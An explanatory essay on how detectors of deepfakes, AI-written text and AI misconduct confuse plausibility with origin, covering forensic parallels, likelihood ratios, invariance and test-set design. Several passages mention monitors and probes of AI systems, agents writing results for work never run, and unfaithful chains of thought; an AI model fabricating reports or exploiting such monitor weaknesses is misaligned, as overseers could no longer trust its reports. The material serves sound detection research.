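# Authenticity and plausibility in detectors of fakes, AI text and AI misconduct

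## What authentic, true and plausible mean for a detector

A detector of fakes examines an item and judges its origin, meaning where it came from and how it was made. The item may be a video, a student's essay, an answer from a language model (a program trained to predict text, the kind behind chatbots) or an AI agent's report on its own work. People use detectors because they did not see the item being made. Judging origin is difficult because an item has a subject as well as traces of how it was made, and some subjects are easier to believe than others.

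In one invented example, a security camera films a deer walking into a pharmacy through the automatic doors, standing at the counter and walking out again. The deer really was there, and the file is exactly what the camera recorded. In another, a haulage firm uses a video generator to make a twelve-second clip of a van reversing into a loading bay, adds a timestamp and sends it to its insurer as proof that the van was at the depot on Tuesday, when it was elsewhere. Many viewers would probably doubt the deer video and believe the van video, and a detector trained on the wrong examples could do the same.

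### Three properties that come apart

An item is authentic when its actual origin matches its claimed origin. The deer clip is authentic because it is presented as camera footage and a camera did record it. A generated picture honestly labelled as generated is also authentic, because the definition depends on the claim. Usage varies. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) reserve "authentic media" for what a camera or microphone captured, so they would call the labelled picture synthetic media. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body, applies the word to facts that anyone can check cryptographically for tampering. The *authenticity* entry in the glossary of InterPARES Trust, an archival research project, defines an authentic record as one that is what it purports to be and is free from tampering.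 It also lists 21 other senses from one earlier dictionary.

An item is true when what it shows or states is so. None of the technical definitions of authenticity guarantees this. *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026), a briefing for libraries, archives and museums, defines content authenticity as verifying that digital content is genuine and unaltered. It stresses that this does not make the content factually correct. Young and colleagues make the same point about signed provenance data, the tamper-evident record of a file's history that C2PA's standard provides for. How far to trust the content depends on how far one trusts the signer. They also describe an attack in which someone feeds a real photograph into an image generator, gets a near copy, and has a detector correctly identify the copy as synthetic. The attacker then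 cites that result to discredit the original. The attack works when people mistake a finding about one file's origin for a finding about the event in the photograph.

Plausibility is how believable or expected the content is to a given judge, whatever its origin. *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* collects definitions that include the degree of fit between a scenario and prior knowledge, and what a person perceives as potentially truthful. Both tie plausibility to somebody's knowledge, so a wildlife officer may find the deer ordinary. The judge can also be a machine, and then what counts as usual depends on its training data.

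Each property can hold without the other two:

- **Authentic only.** A man writes and signs a letter claiming that he has walked to the Moon. The letter really is his.
- **True only.** Someone who has heard about the deer generates a picture of it and posts it as a photograph. The event took place, but no camera took this picture and it looks absurd.
- **Plausible only.** The van clip: no camera recorded it, the van was elsewhere, and nothing about it invites a second look.

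People do not usually separate authenticity, truth and plausibility very well. In *Measuring message credibility*, a study of news, participants rate how well "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe a text, and the three ratings form one scale. A statistical test supported treating them as a single quality. That is reasonable for studying readers' impressions, but anyone who trains or tests a detector on such impressions is using labels that mix authenticity, truth and plausibility.

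A detector can use two kinds of evidence, content cues and origin traces. A content cue is a feature of what an item says or shows, such as its topic, scene, opinion or amount of detail. An origin trace is a feature left by the process that made the item, such as sensor noise, a generator artifact, a log entry or a signature.

### Authentic records and reliable records

Archivists have worked with this distinction for centuries, mostly because of forged charters. Their discipline for it is diplomatics, the study of how documents come into being, what form they take and how they relate to the facts in them. Duranti (1989), in *Diplomatics*, traces its beginnings to 1675, when the scholar Daniel Van Papenbroeck wrongly declared a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I a forgery and so discredited all the charters of that dynasty. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine from the monastery that held most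 of them, replied six years later with a treatise based on some two hundred documents. He compared their material, ink, script, abbreviations, seals and chancery notes, which are nearly all origin traces. Duranti calls the study of a document's content extraneous to diplomatics, since its purpose in examining the form is to evaluate the content.

She separates three kinds of authenticity and holds that they are totally independent. Legal authenticity requires that a public authority has vouched for the document. Diplomatic authenticity requires that the writer followed the practice of the time and place named in the document, and that the person with the authority to sign it did so. Historical authenticity requires that the events it describes took place. If an office follows the rules but issues a certificate with wrong information, the certificate is legally and diplomatically authentic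 but historically false. The reverse was common in the Middle Ages. When fire or war destroyed the deeds to a property, the owners often forged new ones, with counterfeit seals, that contained the same true information.

In a later article Luciana Duranti, in *Reliability and Authenticity*, adds the contrast that matters most for detectors. A record is authentic when it is the document it claims to be. It is reliable when a reader can treat it as the fact it records, as officials treat a sound certificate of citizenship as the citizenship itself. Reliability comes from two things only, the completeness of the record's form and the degree of control over the procedure that created it. Her example is a manager's memo. If the manager signs it and the records office routes it, a reader may safely act on it; if the manager sends the same words straight to an employee's e-mail address, with no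 control at all, the reader should check. Sealing or time-stamping that e-mail proves that it is authentic and makes it no more reliable than it was. (Readers who go to both articles should know that "genuine" changes meaning between them: in 1989 it describes a document that truly is what it purports to be, and in the later piece it is close to "truthful".)

Even a reliable record may not be true. The Society of American Archivists' glossary entry *reliability* notes that a record can satisfy the diplomatic test and still have inaccurate content. The InterPARES 3 Project's *Intellectual Framework* (2008) accordingly lists accuracy as a third property, alongside reliability and authenticity.

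The same reasoning applies to an AI agent's report on an experiment. Text presented only as the agent's report is authentic if the agent wrote it and nobody altered it, but text presented as the outcome of a run is authentic only if the run took place. A log that the computing environment writes automatically, under rules the agent cannot change, is a more reliable record than the agent's summary, for the same reason that the routed memo is more reliable than the e-mail.

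### The two-by-two table

An item can be authentic or fabricated, and plausible or implausible, which gives four kinds of item. The table illustrates each kind with variations on the deer and the van, and adds the verdict of an imaginary detector that responds only to how believable the scene is. A miss is a fabricated item that a detector passes, and a false alarm is an authentic item that it flags.

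| | Plausible content | Implausible content |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic** | Camera footage of a van in a loading bay. Passed: correct | Camera footage of a deer in a pharmacy. Flagged: false alarm |
| **Fabricated** | Generated footage of a van in a loading bay. Passed: miss | Generated footage of a deer in a pharmacy. Flagged: correct |

A detector that judges by plausibility makes all its errors in two cells, authentic but implausible and fabricated but plausible, so only these cells expose it. In the other two, plausibility matches origin, and the imaginary detector scores perfectly without examining origin at all. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 clips in a test set fall in the matching cells, which could easily happen if the compilers took their real footage from daily life and their fakes from viral jokes. The detector then gets 90 percent right. If the 1,000 clips are instead spread evenly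 over a crossed test set, in which authentic and fabricated items each come in plausible and implausible versions, it gets 50 percent right, no better than chance.

Real detectors will usually mix both kinds of evidence. The quantity of interest is therefore the plausibility leak, which is how much a detector's verdict changes when plausibility changes and origin stays the same (a move along one row of the table). The leak can also count against the more plausible item. For example, detectors of AI-written text often treat predictable wording as a sign of a machine, so a more plausible text can be more likely to be flagged.

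Psychologists of reasoning have long used the same design, with logical validity in place of origin. *When fast logic meets slow belief* defines "conflict" items as valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and invalid arguments with believable ones, and gives participants equal numbers of conflict and no-conflict items. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, described in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, participants accepted 90 percent of invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions. They also rejected some valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect of believability was weaker.

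Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, ran the design on language models with 1,280 syllogisms. One of their invalid but plausible items runs: no dogs are cats, no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines. The conclusion is true and does not follow. Here is how often Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, judged validity correctly in each cell of the held-out test portion, first answering at once and then after writing out its reasoning:

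| Argument | Conclusion | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100% | 98.7% |
| Invalid | Implausible | 98.0% | 100% |
| Valid | Implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | Plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% |

Accuracy on the immediate answers averages 81.6 percent, which would suggest fairly competent logical reasoning. In the separate cells, however, accuracy is near perfect where belief and logic agree and not far above chance where they conflict. These results concern whether an argument is valid, not where an item came from, so they can't be used to predict how a deepfake detector will perform. They are still a good reason never to accept a single accuracy figure from a test set unless someone has counted the items in each cell.

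### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most detectors compute a score, with higher values meaning, say, more suspect. To reach a verdict, the detector flags everything at or above a threshold and passes the rest. For example, a detector might give three fabricated clips scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 (the van), and three authentic clips scores of 0.7 (the deer), 0.3 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector misses the van and raises a false alarm over the deer. At 0.8 the deer passes, but so do two of the three fakes. At 0.35 the detector catches every fake but still flags the deer. No threshold gets both the deer and the van right, because the detector scored the authentic deer clip higher than the fabricated van clip.

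AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that ranking without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of authentic items flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random fake above a random authentic item. The six clips make nine pairs of one fake and one authentic item, and the fake scores higher in seven, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Both of the other pairs involve the deer. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is inverted. The imaginary plausibility detector gets 0.5 on an evenly filled crossed test set (counting ties as half) and exactly 0 on a set made up of the two conflicting cells.

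A detector can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold people use. Young and colleagues cite research in which attacks on detectors set to raise few false alarms often pushed the share of deepfakes caught below 70 percent, and sometimes below 30. They also argue that misses by the most confident detectors do the most damage, because people trust those detectors most. They recommend that providers return only "fake" or "real" and withhold the score, since scores help an attacker approximate the detector. This makes outside testing harder, because a tester who sees only labels cannot compute a full AUROC and will not notice a leak that changes the score without moving it across the threshold.

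Some tools for overseeing AI systems examine more than a finished item. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes to produce its next word. A monitor is a model or program that reads an AI system's reasoning, actions or reports and flags misconduct. This reasoning is often a chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

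Neither kind of access removes the confusion by itself. Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a "validity" direction inside their models by subtracting the average activations for arguments the model classified as invalid from the average for those it classified as valid. They built a "plausibility" direction in the same way. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64 (1 would mean identical), compared with 0.10 to 0.13 between validity and an unrelated word-category task. Adding the plausibility direction to the activations could flip the model's judgement of validity. A probe for one property may therefore pick up much of the other. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* points out that explanations in general can be plausible without being faithful to what the model did, or faithful without being plausible, and this applies to chains of thought.

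### What each kind of detector has to establish

A deepfake detector should establish whether a device recorded the media or software synthesised it. A detector of AI-written text should establish whether a person or a machine composed the words, whatever opinion they express. A lie detector, whether it works on testimony or on a model's activations, should establish whether the speaker believes the statement. The statement's truth is a separate question, since people make honest mistakes and a misinformed liar may tell the truth by accident. A monitor that checks an agent's report has to find out whether the agent did the work, since the agent can write the same paragraph of results whether or not it ran anything.

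Ruling out plausibility is most open to dispute in lie detection, where practitioners use it deliberately. According to *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*, the plausibility of an account separates truth tellers from liars better than most other verbal cues, and officials in Australia and the European Union use it widely in asylum interviews. Many researchers remain wary of plausibility because it is subjective, but two countable features, complications in the story and sources that an investigator could verify, explain almost 40 percent of the variance in plausibility ratings. Whether a judge may rely on such a cue depends on how much more likely it is in one kind of account, true or false, than in the other.

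## When content may count as evidence of origin

Statisticians call that comparison a likelihood ratio, which is how often a cue turns up in one kind of item divided by how often it turns up in the other. Calculating this ratio partly answers whether content should affect a detector's verdict. A tester has to settle that question before running any tests, because a detector that treats the deer clip and the van clip differently is at fault only if it should have ignored how believable they are.

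### Prior odds, content and traces

Odds are another way of writing a probability. If one item in ten is fabricated, the odds of fabrication are 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. With F for fabricated, A for authentic, C for the item's content and T for its traces,

$$\frac{P(F\mid C,T)}{P(A\mid C,T)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(A)}\times\frac{P(C\mid F)}{P(C\mid A)}\times\frac{P(T\mid F)}{P(T\mid A)}.$$

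The left side is the odds of fabrication after seeing both the content and the traces, called the posterior odds. The right side multiplies the prior odds by the ratio for the content and the ratio for the traces. A ratio above 1 favours fabrication, a ratio below 1 favours authenticity, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The formula assumes that content and traces are independent given origin, meaning that knowing the content doesn't help predict the traces among fabricated items or among authentic ones. This assumption often fails in small ways. For example, a dim scene makes a genuine recording noisier, so an examiner who ignored the lighting could mistake ordinary noise for a sign of tampering. Replacing the last factor with P(T | F, C) / P(T | A, C) corrects for this by comparing the traces with those normally found in items with that content.

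So even a detector that judges only traces may need to know something about the content. The National Commission on Forensic Science, in *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, drew the line for American crime laboratories in just these terms. Information is relevant to an examiner's task if it could help in judging how probable the physical evidence is under either hypothesis. The surface that a fingerprint came from passes this test, because a curved surface distorts prints. A suspect's confession fails it: the confession makes it likelier that the print is the suspect's, but has no effect on how similar two prints from the same finger should look. By the same test, a video examiner may use the lighting in the pharmacy but not the oddity of finding a deer there. (If a particular generator draws deer badly, the deer becomes relevant too, as a guide to which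 artifacts to look for.)

### When forgers change their habits

Suppose the prior odds that a clip is fabricated are 1 to 9, and its traces favour fabrication by 50 to 1. The scene is plausible, and in past data 10 percent of fakes and 90 percent of authentic items had plausible content, a ratio of 1/9. The posterior odds of fabrication are 1/9 × 1/9 × 50 = 50/81, a probability of 38 percent.

Suppose forgers learn to choose ordinary scenes, so that 90 percent of fakes have plausible content. The content ratio becomes 1, the odds become 50/9, and the probability that the same clip is fabricated is 85 percent. A detector that still uses the old ratio puts it at 38 percent. If the detector flags only clips that are more likely fabricated than not, it wrongly passes this one.

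An example with 10,000 items, 1,000 of them fabricated, shows the effect on error rates. In this example, the suspicious traces appear in half the fakes and 1 percent of the authentic items, which gives the ratio of 50. Each detector flags any item it rates as more than 50 percent likely to be fake.

| Detector | Fakes caught, before | False alarms, before | Fakes caught, after | False alarms, after |
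|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces and content, with the old ratio | 450 | 9 | 50 | 9 |
| Traces only | 500 | 90 | 500 | 90 |

Before the change, using content adds 50 misses but removes 81 false alarms, which reduces total errors (misses plus false alarms) from 590 to 559. After the change, the detector that uses content makes 959 errors, while the one that uses only traces still makes 590.

The operator may not notice that forgers have switched to plausible fakes. The content-using detector catches only implausible fakes, both before and after the switch, so examining the caught fakes would not reveal the change. The operator would see catches fall from 450 to 50 and could easily conclude that there is less forgery.

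### Counting content twice

A person who reviews a detector's output can usually see the item too, and may adjust for its content when the detector has already done so. When the old ratio was correct, 38 percent was the right score for the van scene. A reviewer who sees that score and remembers that ordinary scenes are mostly real might lower the odds by the same factor of 1/9 again, from 50/81 to 50/729, which is a probability of about 6 percent. The reviewer would then expect about 8 fakes among the 131 items in the count of 10,000 that have plausible content and suspicious traces, but there are 50.

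The same mistake distorts the result for the deer scene, which is implausible but has no suspicious traces. The right answer is 34 percent, but a reviewer who applies the content ratio again (9 here, because the scene is implausible) gets 82 percent.

Forensic science has a closely related problem, which Thompson (2011) named the criminalist's paradox in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* A fingerprint examiner who is unsure whether two prints match might learn that the suspect has confessed to touching the object, and then report a match. The examiner is now more likely to be right, since confessions are usually true. But the jury treats the confession and the match as separate pieces of evidence and gives them too much weight together. The match itself is also worth less, because its value depends on how rarely the examiner declares a match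 between prints from different people. If knowing about the confession raises that rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the match loses 90 percent of its value, other things being equal.

Thompson describes the case of Josiah Sutton, a young Texan who was convicted of rape and later cleared by DNA testing. The victim had identified Sutton, and a DNA analyst had reported that he could not be ruled out as a source of the sample. Each knew about the other's evidence. Knowing about the DNA report appears to have strengthened the victim's shaky identification, and knowing about the identification may explain why the analyst misread a result that should have excluded Sutton.

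Nobody knows how often this distorts verdicts, because court cases seldom come with a certain answer to check against. The evidence that it does is indirect. Context has shifted examiners' conclusions in experiments, and *A probabilistic formalization of contextual bias in forensic analysis* (Cuellar, Mauro and Luby, 2021) models how one examiner's bias can spread through the legal system. The evidence about people working with software is more direct. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists treated an AI's predictions and their own information as statistically independent. They also gave the AI too little weight, so the net effect need not be overconfidence. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the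 human alone or the AI alone than to a human assisted by the AI.

Whether double counting happens depends on where the extra information sits in the chain of causes. Gebharter and Sikorski (2026), in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, work through the possibilities for a chain in which the suspect's guilt affects who left a trace, which affects what the expert sees. The expert and the court both have one extra piece of information. The table gives the results for the five realistic cases if the expert uses that information.

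| Further information | Does the Commission's test allow it? | Court that treats every item as separate | Court that reasons about causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect had a motive | No | Counts it twice | Counts it twice |
| DNA from the scene matches | No | Counts it twice | Counts it twice |
| The suspect had visited the scene innocently on another day | No | Counts it twice | Counts it twice |
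| A second examiner has judged the same print | No | Counts it twice | Counts it once |
| The sample was contaminated | Yes | Counts it twice | Counts it once |

Several rows have equivalents in the van clip. The fact that the van was due at the depot every Tuesday is like the motive, because it bears directly on where the van was and the insurer will weigh it anyway. Compression by a messaging app is like contamination, because it alters the traces and the detector can allow for it better than the insurer can.

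For a court that ignores the causal structure, Gebharter and Sikorski recommend a blunt rule that the expert should use only further information the court does not have. Applied to detectors, this rule would exclude content first, because the user can watch the clip but usually cannot read the sensor noise. A careful user could handle a score that includes content, but only if they know that it does, and a percentage alone does not show this.

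### Should a detector use content?

The case for using content starts from the philosophical principle of total evidence, that an inference should use all the relevant evidence available. Rudolf Carnap illustrated it with a judge who disregards relevant facts, which everybody would think wrong. The 31 errors that content prevented before the forgers adapted also illustrate the principle. Some forensic scientists make the same argument about fingerprints, citing an experiment which suggests that examiners who know the DNA result are sometimes more accurate.

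Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, reply that the principle suits whoever makes the final decision, but not every procedure that informs it. A well-defined procedure such as fingerprint comparison should use all the evidence of the kind it is designed for, and the judge should combine the results with everything else. They also quote the psychologist Jeff Kukucka, who pointed out that an untrained person could reach respectable accuracy on fingerprints by copying the DNA result, but nobody would call that person a fingerprint expert. A detector that has learned plausibility is in much the same position. The reply is weaker when no person reviews the output, as with a filter that removes uploads automatically. The detector then makes the final decision, so any case for excluding content has to rest on what forgers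 can do.

Thompson answers "a resounding no" to the question of whether context improves experts' performance in medicine, citing studies from 1963 to 1986. In one of them, clinical information greatly increased false positives in reading heart scans. That answer now looks too strong, since Agarwal and colleagues found that contextual information improved radiologists' performance on average. The paradox is that context can make an expert more accurate overall but less useful as an independent check.

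Content can also help investigators choose what to examine, since they can't examine everything. The National Commission on Forensic Science likewise allows witness statements when investigators decide what to collect and test, but excludes them when an analyst interprets the test. But choosing items by plausibility has the same weakness as detecting fakes by plausibility. In the example, a team that examines only implausible items would at first look at 1,800 items, including 900 of the 1,000 fakes. After the forgers switch, it would look at 1,000 items and find at most 100 fakes, however good its analysis of traces. The team can avoid this by choosing items according to how much harm a fake would do, or by adding a random sample of ordinary-looking items.

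The main argument against using content as evidence is that the forger chooses it. A forger needs skill to remove sensor-level traces but can get a believable scene by changing the prompt. On 26 August 2026, for example, an account on X posted a video of floodwater destroying a village street in Nepal. Nepal had real flooding that day, so the scene was what viewers expected, but Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that the video was AI-generated.

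Keeping the ratio up to date works only if the operator has a sample of fakes found without using plausibility, because a detector that passes plausible fakes also keeps them out of the data used to update it. Updating works better where the maker of the item isn't trying to deceive the detector or can't freely choose its content. For example, a company that labels its own generated clips has no reason to change their subjects when a detector changes.

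One way to address the next objection, double counting, is to tell users what went into the score. Disclosure alone may not be enough, since the radiologists had two sources of information and did not allow for the overlap between them. A better solution is for the detector to report only the likelihood ratio for the traces and leave the prior odds and the content to the user, as forensic experts who report likelihood ratios leave the prior odds to the court. Laboratories also blind their examiners to irrelevant facts.

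The last objection concerns surprising items that are authentic. Thompson argues that forensic science can correct an investigation when the other evidence is misleading, but becomes less able to do so the more that evidence has influenced it. People similarly need a detector most when real footage shows something they find hard to believe. If the detector's score also counts implausibility as a sign of fakery, it repeats in numerical form the prejudice that the owner of the deer clip already faces. A defender of using content can answer that implausible items really were riskier in the old data, where half of them were fake, and that if a false alarm on a surprising item is especially harmful, the operator should raise the threshold for flagging such items and leave the probability alone. This is correct as decision theory, but the operator has to know which surprising items matter, and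 usually nobody knows that until the origin is settled.

On balance, whoever makes the final decision should weigh the content, because they can count it only once and know where the ratio came from. If other people will combine a detector's score with what they see, the detector should judge traces and use content only to work out which traces to expect. The case for scoring content is stronger in an automatic system with no reviewer, provided that the operator keeps measuring the ratio on fakes found by other means.

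### Counterfactual invariance

To test whether a detector keeps to this, one needs an exact version of "the verdict should not change when only the content changes". Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, supply it. Let X be the item, Y the label that the model should predict (here, origin) and Z a property that should not matter (here, plausibility). Write X(z) for the item as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that the output of a predictor f stays the same whatever value Z takes:

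$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

apart from cases with probability zero. If the deer clip had shown a customer and nothing else about its making had differed, the score would have to be identical.

What follows from this depends on the causal structure. For detectors, origin is a cause of the item's features, which Veitch and colleagues call the anti-causal case because the model predicts from effect back to cause:

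```
    origin (Y)  - - - - - - - - -  plausibility (Z)
     |       \                      /       |
     v        v                    v        v
  traces      features affected by both     content cues
```

Arrows show causes. The dashed line shows an association between authenticity and plausibility, neither of which causes the other. The association can come from a common cause or from data selection, as when compilers take real footage from daily life and fakes from viral jokes. A model trained on such data will use the content cues on the right, because they indicate plausibility, which predicts origin in that data. An invariant detector can use only the cues on the left, which plausibility does not affect.

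Nobody can observe the same clip with and without its deer, so Veitch and colleagues derive a condition that can be checked in ordinary data. In the anti-causal case, an invariant predictor's scores must be independent of Z given Y, so plausible and implausible fakes must have the same distribution of scores, as must plausible and implausible authentic items. The overall rates for plausible and implausible items may still differ, since one group may contain more fakes.

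This independence also protects a detector when forgers change their habits. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) shows in a short derivation that once the scores depend on origin alone, the distribution of predictions depends only on how the detector performs on each class and on the share of fakes. The link between content and origin has no effect, which is why the second row of the earlier table did not change. This protection holds only if the share of fakes and the traces stay the same.

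Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on models that classify text, mostly product reviews. In one experiment they planted a false cue by altering common words (turning "the" into "thexxxxx") and penalised the model during training for violating the independence condition. When they then changed the cue, the predicted label changed in 1.4 percent of cases, compared with at least 2.8 percent under a penalty designed for a different causal structure. In another experiment they varied the association between sentiment and the label. When the association reversed, models without a penalty lost a lot of accuracy. Models with the right penalty lost less, but were somewhat less accurate on data like their training data. The worked example shows the same trade-off, though none of the models in these experiments was judging origin.

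A detector can pass the independence test and still be far from invariant, as Fawkes and Evans (2023) show in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. Suppose 100 fakes each have a plausible and an implausible version, and a detector flags 50 of each. It may have flagged the same 50 fakes both times, or it may have reversed its verdict on every fake. The rates are equal in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing the verdicts on the two versions of each fake.

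Strict invariance can also be too strong a requirement. Many useful features are in the middle of the diagram, such as noise that depends on both the camera and the lighting. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that an invariant predictor discards these features even when they would help in every setting. Their method also discards more than necessary when traces and content share a common cause, for instance if people in some places film with older phones. Fawkes and Evans prove that, for models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can almost never use any feature that Z affects. A small plausibility leak is therefore a more sensible target than none for most real detectors.

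The definition needs most care where content and origin are causally linked. The link does little harm when origin affects content. Generators make absurd scenes easy to produce, so fabrication may cause implausible content. The content is then real evidence of origin, which an invariant detector cannot use. Invariance is still a fair demand, because editing the deer out of a generated clip does not make the clip authentic. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) trains image models on this principle by changing the effect and penalising the model if its prediction of the cause changes.

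The problem is worse when the topic affects who writes the essay, as when students write about topics they enjoy and give dull ones to a chatbot. Changing the topic would then have changed the author, and with it all the traces of authorship. Every feature therefore depends on the topic, and by the result of Fawkes and Evans, almost the only detector invariant to topic is one that gives every essay the same score. A tester can avoid this with a narrower test that changes the topic but keeps the author fixed, which is why the definition of the plausibility leak holds origin constant.

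In *MELD*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) held content constant instead. They trained a detector of AI-written text partly on human passages paired with AI rewrites of the same content. On 400 new pairs, the detector gave every rewrite a higher score than its human source. They also varied the formatting while keeping content and authorship fixed, but did not vary how believable the text was.

Varying only a text's plausibility is difficult. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which concerns models that grade answers, describes ideal counterfactual versions of a text as intractable. It instead uses rewrites by a language model prompted to change one attribute and as little else as possible. This approach doesn't work for a detector of AI-written text, because a person's essay that a machine has rewritten to be less plausible is no longer entirely that person's work.

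## Building a test set that separates plausibility from origin

A tester can build a crossed test set, in which plausibility gives no information about origin, even though they cannot make an item implausible without changing something else about it. Suppose the insurer that received the van clip wants to test a video detector before using it on claims.

### The procedure in order

The tester first writes down the origin question, including its borderline cases. For the insurer, the question might be whether a camera recorded the clip and nobody has since changed anything except its length and compression. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026), a test of AI-text detectors on social-media posts about disasters, counts a person's post as human even after a language model has corrected its spelling. Whether a post is true doesn't affect its label, though it often did in earlier work. *Adapting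 Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) criticised studies that treated all machine-generated text as fake news, whatever its factual content.

The tester next lists every feature that a detector could use as a proxy for origin. These include content cues, such as the subject, the setting and how dramatic the event is, and differences in how the items were collected. For images, *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) lists size, aspect ratio, compression format, preprocessing and collection procedure, along with semantic content and unequal class sizes. The tester then varies plausibility deliberately and tries to hold the other features equal.

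People who do not know the origin of the items then rate how plausible each one is. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that readers discount accurate content once they learn that a machine wrote it. Raters who knew the origin would mark down the fabricated items, which would restore the correlation between plausibility and origin. Blinded raters can still guess the origin from visible flaws. Someone who notices that a van driver has six fingers may call the whole scene unlikely, even if it only shows the van reversing into a loading bay. One remedy is to show raters a written description, such as "a deer walks into a pharmacy and stands at the counter", and ask how likely it is that something like this happened. This loses visual detail, so it's worth having a second group rate some of the actual clips.

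People should be asked to rate how plausible an item is, because asking whether it is real mixes plausibility with origin. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly identified machine-written text 58.6 percent of the time when its content was fake, but only 44.6 percent of the time when it was legitimate. Rating sessions should also be short, because fatigue probably affects plausibility ratings. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of 2,318 judgments of news texts, found that fatigue limits how long people can keep detecting machine text.

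Once the items are rated, the tester fills all four cells, preferably with the same number of items in each. Balancing a test set this way is normal practice elsewhere in machine learning. For example, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) tests image classifiers on 1,000 samples balanced over both the class and the misleading feature. If a cell is empty, the test can miss the error it is meant to find. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023), detectors caught nearly all machine-written fake news but did much worse on fake news written by people. They had probably learned to treat machine style as a sign of falsehood. The test data contained no true news written by a machine, so it couldn't show whether the detectors would flag that too.

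As well as equalizing the counts, the tester should match the plausibility ratings of authentic and fabricated items within each column, by discarding or replacing items. If the authentic items in the plausible column average 6.5 on a seven-point scale and the fabricated ones average 5.2, plausibility still predicts origin within that column. Dropping all items with middling ratings makes the contrast between columns cleaner, but the measured leak will then probably be larger than it would be on ordinary material.

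Last, the tester checks that nothing else differs between the cells. The simplest check is to count how often a feature appears with each label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) does this for a dataset in which models judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Every example containing "nobody is" had the same label in the original data, but only half had that label in the rebuilt test set. The insurer's tester would want half the clips with a visible timestamp to be fabricated, and would count plausible and implausible clips separately, because opposite imbalances in the two groups can cancel out in the total.

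### Four ways to fill the cells

In a **matched pair**, an authentic item and a fabricated one share a brief. Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, had language models write articles from the headlines of published ones, and kept a machine article only if they could retrieve the human original. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) pairs real and generated images that share captions. *REALIS* (2026), a set of 1.43 million images covering 42 generators, derives each prompt from a real image, filters real and generated images in the same way, and never uses the same prompt in both training and test data.

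However, a brief controls only what it mentions. The brief "a deer in a shop" leaves the shop, the light and the camera angle to the generator, which may well produce typical ones, so raters need to see both members of a pair. The subjects of the pairs also come from the authentic items, so a collection that starts from ordinary photographs will have very few implausible items, even if it is large.

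A tester can keep the content the same and vary the origin by specifying the content in more detail than a headline does. Zhou and Zhan reduced each human post to a card of facts (earthquake, Philippines, magnitude 7.2, 82 dead) and gave a language model the card without the original wording. But short posts leave little room for variation. In 7 percent of cases, the machine's post was identical to the proofread version of the human one, so a detector that sees only the text cannot label both correctly.

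For images, researchers pass a photograph through part of an image generator, which returns a nearly identical copy with some of the generator's artifacts. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, object that making such a copy starts with encoding a real image, which ordinary generation does not do. The copy therefore carries traces that ordinary fakes do not, and a detector trained on copies may learn to recognize the model that made them. A detector that does well when tested on copies may still fail on images generated from a prompt.

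**Same origin, different content.** Pairs of this kind measure the plausibility leak most directly. Zhou and Zhan applied the idea to emotion, rewriting their machine posts to express fear, sadness, anger or hope while keeping the facts. These pairs do not show whether a detector catches fakes, so the tester needs both authentic and fabricated pairs. Authentic pairs are harder to get, because editing a recording changes its origin. The insurer could film the same doorway twice with the same camera on the same evening, once with a customer and once with a tame deer. Both clips would be staged, but they would still count as authentic because the origin label depends only on whether a clip is camera footage.

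A tester can **reverse the correlation** by filling only the two cells in which the cue points the wrong way. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues built three such sets for probes meant to separate a model's true answers from its false ones. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, and the false one, "[11]", follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored an AUROC below 0.5 on this set, so they tended to rank the false answer as more truthful. In one of the other sets, the true answer is the one the model is less likely to produce, and in the other it contradicts the belief of a character the model is playing.

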